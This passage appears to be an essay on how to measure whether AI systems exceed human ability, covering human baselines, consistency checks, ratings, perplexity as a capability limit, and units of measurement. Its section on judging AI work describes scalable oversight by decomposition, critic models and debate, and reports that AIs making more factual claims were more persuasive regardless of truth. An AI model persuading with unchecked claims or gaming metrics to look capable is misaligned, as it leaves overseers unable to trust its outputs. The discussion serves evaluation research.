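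The human data is a bigger problem. Most groups have only two to four results. The lab lists two for top performers, and they come from different people. One is from the top player on GeoBench, a test that uses images, and the other is from a three-time Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist who got 90% on a set of hard problems. The lab also lists two results for committees. One is the 35% of problems that Epoch's eight contest teams solved between them. The other, 79.6%, is the rate at which finance experts agreed with each other, which isn't a test score.

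The lab also left out eight of the 38 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI, because their designers had made them easy for people and hard for AI. With those included, average people ranked above experts, because average people had mostly taken common-sense tests that were hard for models, while experts had taken difficult science tests. Leaving out the eight benchmarks restores a sensible order among the human groups, but it also removes tasks on which people did better than models, so the result is at best a scale for technical and scientific questions.

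One reader objected that models can't have overtaken average people and experts, since both are still employable. The lab replied that real experts had taken these tests and scored lower than the leading models. This fairly defends the data, but a label such as "Domain Expert" suggests a comparison with someone's whole job. The lab's forecast that models will match the top performers around October 2027 is weaker still, because its margin of error doesn't include the uncertainty in the top performers' score.

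### Contradictions as evidence

Evaluators can sometimes find mistakes without knowing any right answers. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance and its opposite a 40% chance is wrong somewhere, whatever happens, because exactly one of the two will occur. If the true chance of the event is $q$, the two errors add up to

$$|0.70 - q| + |0.40 - (1-q)| \ge 0.10$$

A bettor could sell this forecaster both bets for $1.10 and would have to pay out exactly $1.

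In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed testing superhuman systems by looking for contradictions in their outputs. They found a chess engine that gave conflicting evaluations of equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the criminal record. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and colleagues measured contradictions between forecasts by the profit a bettor could make from them. Forecasters with fewer contradictions also tended to be more accurate once the outcomes were known.

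That correlation makes the checks useful for comparing forecasters early, but passing them doesn't prove ability. Someone who copied a coherent set of probabilities from an almanac 30 years out of date would pass every check. A system can also learn to remove contradictions without learning anything about the world. The forecaster above could average the two implied estimates, 70% and 60%, and answer 65% and 35%. This always lowers the total squared error by 0.005, but if the true chance is 10%, the 65% forecast is still 55 percentage points off.

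Failing a consistency check also doesn't show that a system is worse than people. The chess engine gave contradictory evaluations and would still have beaten any grandmaster. Showing that a system is superhuman requires an upper limit on how wrong it is, and consistency checks provide only a lower one.

### Systems as opponents and judges

Chess programs can be tested against each other, and ratings can be used to compare players who never meet. If one program beats the world champion at odds of 10 to 1, and a newer program beats the first at the same odds, the newer one should beat the champion at odds of 100 to 1. This works far above human level because the rules determine who wins.

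Using a new program's results against an older one to estimate its odds against a human champion assumes that strength can be measured on a single scale. The newer program may have learned to exploit a weakness in the older one that the champion doesn't share, in which case the odds can't be multiplied. Games can also stop distinguishing between the strongest players. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, notes that the best chess engines would draw almost endlessly from the normal starting position, so tournaments give them unbalanced positions instead, and wonders whether the engines are then still playing chess.

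A large rating lead does not necessarily mean a large difference in ability. Lewis gives the example of two job applicants, Alice and Bob, where Alice is 10% more productive. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will choose Alice nearly every time, which will look like total dominance. An employer who can only detect differences of 50% will choose each applicant about equally often.

Most work has no rules that decide the winner, so someone has to judge it, and AI can help. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to do this. One is to split a task into parts small enough for a person to check. For example, many people who couldn't judge a 50,000-line program can check whether one short function handles an empty list correctly. This method assumes that the faults are inside the parts, not in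 how they fit together.

A second model can also act as a critic and point out suspected mistakes. The judge then has to check specific objections, which is often much easier than searching the whole answer for errors. The critic adds little if it is a near-copy of the system under test, because it will probably miss the same mistakes.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. This method assumes that false claims are easier to expose than to defend. Hackenburg's persuasion experiments give some reason to doubt that, since AIs that made more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true. But those conversations had no opposing AI, which might have caught the false claims.

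Evaluators can test all these methods on questions to which they know the answer and the judge doesn't. An early OpenAI experiment on training shows how useful hidden answers are. The researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model at about the level of GPT-2, and Huang and colleagues report that the result typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. A system can therefore learn from flawed labels without being limited to the level of the model that produced them. The researchers could see this only because they had the correct answers. If they had graded GPT-4 against the weaker model's labels, it would have lost marks wherever it avoided that model's mistakes.

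### Predicting text

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a yardstick that needs neither experts nor judges. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, recommends measuring how well a model predicts text. For each word fragment in a document, the model gives a probability to every possible continuation, and the document itself shows which one was right. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the fragment that really came next, then

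$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

Lower loss and lower perplexity are better. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time.

OpenAI measures this on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and reports that models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. By the formula above, the typical probability of the right fragment rose from 37% to 47%. No one could have predicted from those two percentages that models at 47% would solve open mathematical problems. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes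 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on limits that use loss together with other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they can monitor their models well enough. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Such a limit requires a score that corresponds to human ability, which perplexity doesn't provide. Programmers don't practise guessing the next fragment of someone else's code, so their scores would reveal little about how well they program.

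Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's curve, but sees three drawbacks in using loss to set limits. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them: loss doesn't capture what models gain from reinforcement learning, developers can shift it by changing how they train or test, and a cap on it would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Kaplan's comparison of loss with Anthropic's capability index supports the first point well.

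| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but differ by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of the others, but o3 scores 12 points higher. Mowshowitz similarly notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although they came out almost three years apart.

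Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress perplexity misses. Ivanov predicted the ECI ratings of 19 downloadable reasoning models from their perplexity and release date. Among models with equal perplexity, ratings still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best downloadable models improved. The confidence interval for that share is 35% to 75%, and Ivanov isn't sure that the result holds for the leading companies' private models. Perplexity can also be manipulated. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is.

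Companies can't compare their models' losses directly, because each company tests on its own code. A company can therefore use perplexity to tell whether its next model predicts text better than its last, but perplexity is poor evidence of how capable either model is compared with people.

### The problem of units

Even if evaluators solved all these problems and knew for certain that a system was above the best human, they might still be unable to agree on how far above. Lewis argues that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which each additional point means the same improvement.

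The ECI appears to have such units, but they come from the choice of curve. With the logistic curve, going from 50% to 73% counts as the same improvement as going from 88% to 95%, though nothing about the models requires this. Lewis points out that Ho and colleagues also tried a curve made of straight lines, which fitted their data about equally well.

The choice of curve matters most at the top of the scale. With the logistic curve, the two models above, which scored 98.2% and 99.97%, are 20 and 40 points above the hardest test. With a normal distribution, the same scores are 2.1 and 3.4 standard deviations above the midpoint, so the second model is only 1.6 times as far above it as the first, rather than twice as far. To tell which curve is right, evaluators would need precise error rates in the range where errors are rarest.

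Time horizons have a natural unit, the minute, but Lewis shows that counting every minute equally leads to a strange conclusion. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so the gain of 426 minutes between these two versions would be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Taking logarithms avoids that conclusion, but it also turns the steady exponential growth into a straight line. Ho and colleagues found that ECI-style ability closely tracks the logarithm of the time horizon, so the two measures may show the same progress in different units, with steady growth in ECI and exponential growth in minutes.

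Adding new benchmarks also changes the scale. The ECI began rising faster in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models and test designers introduced many reasoning tests. Lewis finds that the newer benchmarks separate models more sharply, which might explain some of the apparent acceleration, but considers the evidence far from conclusive. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* concludes that the acceleration was real on several measures, though it may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify.

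Lewis doesn't deny that scores can put models in order, or that some gaps are obviously larger than others. A reader commenting on *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that even temperature is less simple than it looks, because removing one degree is much harder near absolute zero than at room temperature. Scientists settled on a scale because it helped them predict things. Lewis agrees that AI measurement might develop in the same way, but thinks it has further to go.

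*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt at a real unit of measurement. It builds problems backwards from their answers, so the examiner can be weaker than the system it tests. The examiner starts with a rule, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", generates a sequence from it, and shows only the beginning for the system to continue. The examiner rejects any sequence that an equally simple rule would continue differently. For example, it rejects a, b, b, c, c because the next letter could be c (one a, two b's, three c's) or d (one a, then two of each letter).

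The difficulty of a problem, in bits, is

$$-\log_2 P(\text{rule} \mid \text{sequence}) + \log_2(\text{steps})$$

where $P$ is the probability that a fixed language model gives to the rule's wording after reading the sequence, and the steps are those needed to run the rule. The examiner uses the cheapest rule it can find. Each extra bit doubles the search needed to find the answer, so a ten-bit difference always means about a thousand times as much search. Twelve language models did worse as difficulty rose, and their abilities on this scale agreed fairly well with the ECI (a correlation of 0.76). The problems that the examiner could certify extended through a range of about 190 bits beyond the strongest model.

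This answers Manheim well, because the answer key is right even when no person or model can find the solution. It only partly answers Lewis, who says a similar repair of the ECI produces "the right ruler for the wrong thing". The bits measure how much search it takes to find a pattern in a sequence, and nobody knows how many bits correspond to a better cancer treatment. The examiner might also miss a simpler rule, which would make the problem easier than its rating.

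The best reply to Lewis is more modest and close to Lewis's own recommendation. A system can be better than every human without any agreed unit, since that requires only a ranking. On many particular tasks, the size of the lead can also be measured, in units such as deaths per thousand patients, crashes per million miles, or the odds of winning a game. These measurements can't be combined into a total. A system that makes half as many diagnostic errors as the best radiologists and writes programs that run three times as fast as the best engineers' is superhuman at both tasks, but no calculation turns the two leads into one distance above people.
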